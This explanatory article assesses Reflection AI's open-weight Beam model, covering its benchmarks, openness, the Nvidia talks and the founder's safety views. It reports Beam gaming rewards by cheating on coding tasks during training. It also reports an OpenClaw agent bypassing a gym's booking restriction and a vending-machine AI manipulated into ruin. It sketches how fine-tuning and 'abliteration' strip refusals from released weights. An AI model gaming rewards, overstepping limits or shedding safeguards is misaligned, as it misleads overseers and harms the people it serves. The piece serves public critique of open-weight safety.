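| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.1 | 63.8 | 56.4 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software features) | 43.3 | – | – | 44.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 66.1 | 54.3 | 46.4 | 62.1 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 36.0 | 29.7 | 26.7 | 40.5 | 46.9 | 39.1 |

Beam is well ahead of both American models. It roughly matches GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Reflection set out to match, with a little over half as many active parameters. That is a good result for a company's first model. However, Reflection's claim to have advanced the Western frontier leaves out Muse Spark Open, which Meta released the day before Beam's weights and calls the most capable American open-weight model.

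The comparison with DeepSeek is more damaging, because DeepSeek also promotes its models as efficient. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with V4.1 Flash, but Marshall noticed that Reflection's chart of scores against token use left out DeepSeek. The later technical report lists V4.1 Flash, which beats Beam by more than 30 points on DeepSWE and uses fewer active parameters. By Reflection's own method of estimating compute, Beam would have to finish a task with about a third fewer tokens than V4.1 Flash to use the same amount of compute. Beam may do so, but Reflection has not shown that it does.

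Independent results are also mixed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis said early signs suggested that Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence. But Beam scored 30 on the firm's overall index and came tenth among open-weight models, according to FutureSearch. The index somewhat disadvantages a model built for coding, because a quarter of it covers factual knowledge, made-up answers and expert exam questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Even so, Beam falls well short of the aim Antonoglou stated in early 2026, which was for Reflection's first models to be the best open models available.

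Customers also cannot yet check whether the model saves them money, because at its release Reflection had not set a price and was offering its hosted version free during a public test.

### What is open and what is not

Beam's weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Meta's stricter licence for Muse Spark Open requires products to display the model's name and larger companies to get a separate agreement before selling access to it.

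Besides the weights, Reflection released compressed versions of Beam for smaller computers, code for fine-tuning it, and tools for measuring how a customer's changes affect its abilities and safeguards, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). It also released a small "drafter" model that speeds Beam up by proposing several tokens at a time for Beam to check. The technical report, which followed in November, gives the proportions of the training data, the main settings and a detailed account of the RL.

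The company has not released the full pre-training data or the complete training pipeline, so other developers can adapt Beam and learn from its methods but can't reproduce it. The report's only description of the models that judged data and rewards is "internally configured", which makes that part of the work hard to check. Laskin had said in October 2025 that the datasets and full pipeline would mostly stay private, so the company has not broken a promise. The omissions do weaken Antonoglou's claim that Reflection is the only frontier laboratory truly committed to open science. Ai2 shares much more of how it makes its models, although those models are less capable.

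### The talks with Nvidia

On 10 October 2026, between Beam's preview and its release, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was discussing investing more in Reflection or buying it outright. The talks were at an early stage, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, adds that the companies might arrange an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would take on Reflection's staff and technology without a lengthy review.

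There is no sign of a completed deal. *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026), the most recent account, still described the talks as early-stage on 30 November, but it relies on Financial Times and Bloomberg reports and adds little to them.

Nvidia already supplies the chips that Reflection trains on, owns part of the company, and competes with it through Nemotron. If Nvidia bought Reflection, anyone who had downloaded Beam could keep using it, because the Apache licence is perpetual. But customers who chose Reflection to avoid depending on a large American technology company would then depend on one for Beam's successor.

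## What does Antonoglou say about safety and about who should control powerful AI?

Antonoglou's main stated worry about powerful AI is that too few people will have access to it. When Ksenia Se asked him in early 2026 what concerned him as a builder of such systems, he told Turing Post that power was concentrating in a few closed laboratories, and that the gap was growing between what happened inside them and what other researchers could work on. He said he felt "almost a moral obligation" to build models that the rest of the research community could use.

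Antonoglou blamed competition for the big laboratories' decision to stop publishing their work. He said DeepMind had published its work on DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and that the laboratories stopped publishing only after ChatGPT led them to compete with one another.

Reflection AI makes the same argument in grander terms on its research page. It calls building superintelligence and making it accessible to everyone the defining project of our time, and promises that openness will keep that power from being "captured by a few".

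Antonoglou also gave a talk on the subject to business executives. According to a summary by Sierra Ventures, the venture capital firm that hosted the talk, he argued that the United States urgently needs powerful open models of its own because some of the best now come from China. The summary describes the goal as a balance in which open and closed systems coexist. He was more ambitious with Se, telling her he wanted Reflection to eventually build the best models in the world.

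### How far open weights spread power

Publishing a model's weights does give other people something lasting, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy.

But the copy is only useful to someone who can run it. At two bytes per parameter, Beam's 501.3 billion parameters fill about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and even the most compressed version needs at least 250 gigabytes. Universities, companies and governments can manage that, but most individuals will have to use Beam through a firm that hosts it.

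The ability to make the next model also remains concentrated. Very few organisations can afford the thousands of chips used to train Beam, so most people who download it will still depend on Reflection or a similar company for a much better successor.

Reflection could also stop publishing. Antonoglou says the big laboratories were open until competition made openness a disadvantage. Reflection would face the same pressure if it had a model well ahead of its rivals'. Beam would stay public, but only the company's promise commits it to releasing later models.

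The national argument has a different weakness, which is that Beam's licence lets Chinese companies use the model as freely as American ones. An open American model can make American companies less dependent on Chinese models, but it can't give the United States an exclusive advantage.

### What he leaves out

Wider access does not solve two problems that many AI safety researchers work on. One is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that is doing something harmful.

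Antonoglou mentioned neither safety nor who should control powerful AI when Se asked about his concerns, and neither topic appears in Sierra Ventures' summary of his talk. He also gave a live interview in Davos in January 2026. Heath's introduction to it in *Inside Reflection* (2026) lists the subjects as open models, Antonoglou's research at DeepMind, sovereign AI and the partnership with Nvidia, but not safety.

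Reflection AI said just as little about safety in its launch statement of March 2025. It came closest when it hoped that user feedback would "help shape the future of responsibly designed AI". It did not mention alignment or loss of control, which is a striking omission from a statement about superintelligence, even by the company's narrow definition.

Interviews are weak evidence of what someone thinks in private, and Antonoglou's interviewers seldom pressed him on these risks. He also thinks of AGI as a productivity tool, which may partly explain his silence, since the obvious worry about a useful tool is who gets it. But his company wants a system that discovers new methods by itself. Such a system would be harder to supervise, because people might not understand its methods well enough to notice when something had gone wrong.

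When Beam cheated on software tasks during training, it was learning to earn the reward without doing the work, which is a small version of the alignment problem. Releasing the weights lets outsiders study this behaviour, but someone still has to find a way to prevent it.

### The argument from many eyes

When Antonoglou does talk about safety, he presents it as a benefit of openness. He told Se that science advances through peer review, in which researchers test each other's ideas, and that they can only test a model properly if they have it. He said outsiders find blind spots that a model's developers missed and devise fixes. He compared this to open-source software, which he said tends to be safer because more people examine and test the code.

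Reflection had taken the same position in October 2025, when it announced its $2 billion funding round. According to eeNews Europe, it argued that openness improves safety rather than undermining it.

Se offered OpenClaw as a counterexample. This open-source agent became well known in early 2026 for how much it could do by itself and for its serious security weaknesses (Dellinger, 2026, *An AI Hacked Into a Gym to Secure a Spot*). Antonoglou replied that OpenClaw had been "a good thing". He said that people inside the big laboratories already knew that an agent with access to a computer can surprise even experts, but that many people outside learned this from OpenClaw, and researchers then began looking for solutions. He predicted that "only good things will come out of it".

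An incident that August makes this look too optimistic. An Australian who worked for an AI company asked OpenClaw to book him a class at his gym. The agent searched the gym website's code and found that it could book a place several weeks ahead, well before booking normally opened. The harm was trivial, but the agent had bypassed a restriction to complete an ordinary errand. This happened after months of public discussion, and to a user who worked in the industry.

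The case is also weaker evidence about open weights than either Se or Antonoglou suggested. Anyone can read and change OpenClaw, the software that connects a model to a computer, but the model itself can be closed. The model in the gym incident was Claude, which Anthropic can retrain, monitor or refuse to supply. If the Australian had been running a downloaded model, no company would have had those options.

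### Where the comparison with software fails

When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers write a fix and users install it. Some users are slow, but most have a reason to update because the flaw puts them at risk.

This works reasonably well for accidents with open models. If Beam tended to delete files by mistake, its users would want a corrected version, and outside researchers might well find the cause sooner than Reflection could alone. They would have less information than a programmer reading source code, because nobody can read a model's parameters the way they read code, and Reflection has not released the full training data. But they could examine the model's internal workings, which a closed developer rarely allows.

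The comparison with software doesn't fit misuse, because it depends on users wanting the fix, and the users who matter most here want the dangerous behaviour. If Reflection discovered that Beam gave useful help with a cyberattack, it could publish a safer version, but an attacker would keep the old one.

OpenAI acknowledged this in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), saying that it could not add protections or revoke access after releasing its open-weight models. It also warned that businesses using the models might need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products. A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close an account, but it cannot see the conversations of people who run the released weights themselves.

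The safeguards inside the model are also easier to remove when an attacker has the weights. A developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its parameters, and someone else can adjust them again. One way is fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on examples of compliance. Another is "abliteration", which suppresses the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Both cost far less than training the model did. Developers therefore learn little about the worst case if they test only the version they ship, and they also have to alter the model as an attacker would and measure what it can then do.

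### The replies

Defenders of open weights have good answers to part of this, and Antonoglou stresses the one about outside research. He told Se that universities need a frontier model they can work on to contribute to safety. Some of the most useful experiments require the weights, including attempts to read a model's internal activity or to make its refusals harder to remove. Without open models, only the companies' own staff and a few invited outsiders could do this work on capable systems.

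Another benefit is private deployment, which lets a hospital keep its confidential records from any supplier. But the same privacy also protects criminals, because the developer cannot monitor everyone else who has downloaded the model while leaving the hospital's conversations private.

Another reply concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one protects nobody. Meta used this reasoning for a model that writes and analyses code. It tested the model for potentially catastrophic abilities and misaligned behaviour, concluded in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem, and released the weights.

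The reasoning is sound for a single release, but the standard it sets can drift over many. Suppose developers accept any model that is at most 5 per cent more capable than the best one already available. After ten such releases, the best open model could be about 63 per cent more capable than the one available at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each step looked small. A developer can avoid this by also refusing to release any model that reaches a fixed level of dangerous ability, whatever its rivals have done.

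The best defence of releasing Beam is probably that it added little marginal risk. Stronger open models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, already outperformed it on coding tasks, so an attacker who wanted a capable coding model had little reason to choose Beam. That defence holds only while Reflection is behind, and Antonoglou told Heath that he hoped to release the most powerful open-weight model in the world. If he succeeds, Reflection can no longer point to a stronger model that anyone can download, and it will need better evidence that its own is safe to release.

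### Reflection's safety work

The company's formal safety work seems to have come late. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve companies with published policies for managing the risks of their most advanced models. The list included Meta, Nvidia and Cohere but not Reflection, though Reflection had not yet released a model of its own.

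The following month, Reflection was looking for someone to lead its safety work. According to its job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff* (13 January 2026), the lead would be responsible for attacking the company's models to find their weaknesses, then work with an existing alignment team to turn the findings into safeguards. Reflection previewed Beam less than nine months later.

Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff*, a more recent but undated advertisement for a safety researcher, shows a much larger programme. It refers to two published documents, an Open Safety Framework and a Beam Safety Technical Report. The researcher would test for loss of control and for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The results would help the company decide whether to release a model. So Reflection now treats loss of control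 as a risk to measure, even though Antonoglou has said little about it in public.

The advertisement is good evidence of what the company thinks its safety staff should do, but it doesn't show how much they have done. Reflection includes no test results and doesn't state what level of risk would stop a release.

Some of the listed work addresses problems specific to open weights. Reflection wants to make its models harder to alter through fine-tuning and abliteration. It describes this as a research problem, so it evidently does not consider it solved. It also wants to check that safeguards still work after it compresses a model to run on smaller machines. The measuring tools it released with Beam help careful customers avoid weakening the safeguards by accident, but they do not stop anyone from weakening them deliberately.

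Reflection also plans to supply classifiers, programs that flag harmful requests and answers, for other firms to run alongside its models. It wants them to catch nearly all harmful cases without raising too many false alarms, which is hard when few requests are harmful. Suppose 1,000 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest finds 990 harmful requests and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alert in eleven is real. A hosting company may decide that the classifier is worth the trouble, but someone running Beam privately can leave it out.

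Reflection wants to build defensive tools for cybersecurity and biology and give vetted security teams access to them, and to "more capable models over time". This is a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but it suggests that Reflection may not always offer its strongest systems to everyone at once. That would fit poorly with its promise of intelligence for everyone and would be close to what some closed laboratories do.

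### Beam's refusals

Reflection's main published safety claim about Beam, made in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, concerns how often the model refuses a harmful request or pivots away from it. By that measure, the company reports, Beam beats every other open-weight model on the Pareto frontier. Pivoting presumably means steering the user towards something harmless. A model is on the frontier if no other model beats it on one measure without doing worse on another. The comparison therefore leaves out any less competitive model that refuses more often, so it doesn't show that Beam is the safest open model.

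A high refusal rate can also come from a model that refuses too much, like the chatbot in Laskin's example. To rule this out, Reflection would have to report how often Beam refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The company lists tracking this "over-refusal" as one of its safety researchers' duties.

The rate also applies to Beam as Reflection released it. It is useful to a business that plans to run the model unchanged, but much less useful for predicting what Beam will do for someone who has retrained it to comply.

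### Putting Beam in charge of a business

Refusal tests mostly use plainly harmful requests. Agents can also fail because someone deceives them or they make a series of poor decisions. To look for such failures, Reflection has a partnership with Andon Labs in which Beam runs a real business.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, specialises in this kind of trial. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the company helped set up an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock. In April 2026 the company opened a shop with an AI manager. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) reports that the manager decided to fire a human employee that August. Both episodes came before Beam's release.

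Such a trial is worth running because it can reveal failures that a refusal test would miss. People talked the vending machine into bad decisions until it lost everything, though nobody asked it for anything such a test would count as dangerous. Beam is meant for long tasks inside companies, where customers and suppliers may have reasons to mislead it, so its resistance to deception matters at least as much as its refusals. A single business is a small sample, so trials like this are better at revealing kinds of failure than at measuring how often they happen. Andon Labs also benefits from the publicity, and Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing.

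### Positions on policy

The legal status of open weights became a political question in the United States in 2026. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, came out on 24 July. The software developer Simon Willison read it as an attempt to head off any US government move to ban or limit open-weight models on safety grounds.

Reflection plainly shares the letter's aim, since a ban would end its business in its present form. Willison names Nvidia, which owns part of Reflection, among the signatories. He does not name Reflection, but he names only a handful of the 235, so Reflection may also have signed.

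Reflection's actions suggest that it favours faster development. It is already training a larger open-weight model and wants each release to bring open models closer to the best closed ones. A closed laboratory that decided it had moved too quickly could restrict its newest model while it worked on the safeguards. Reflection could delay its next release, but it could not withdraw a model whose weights it had already published.
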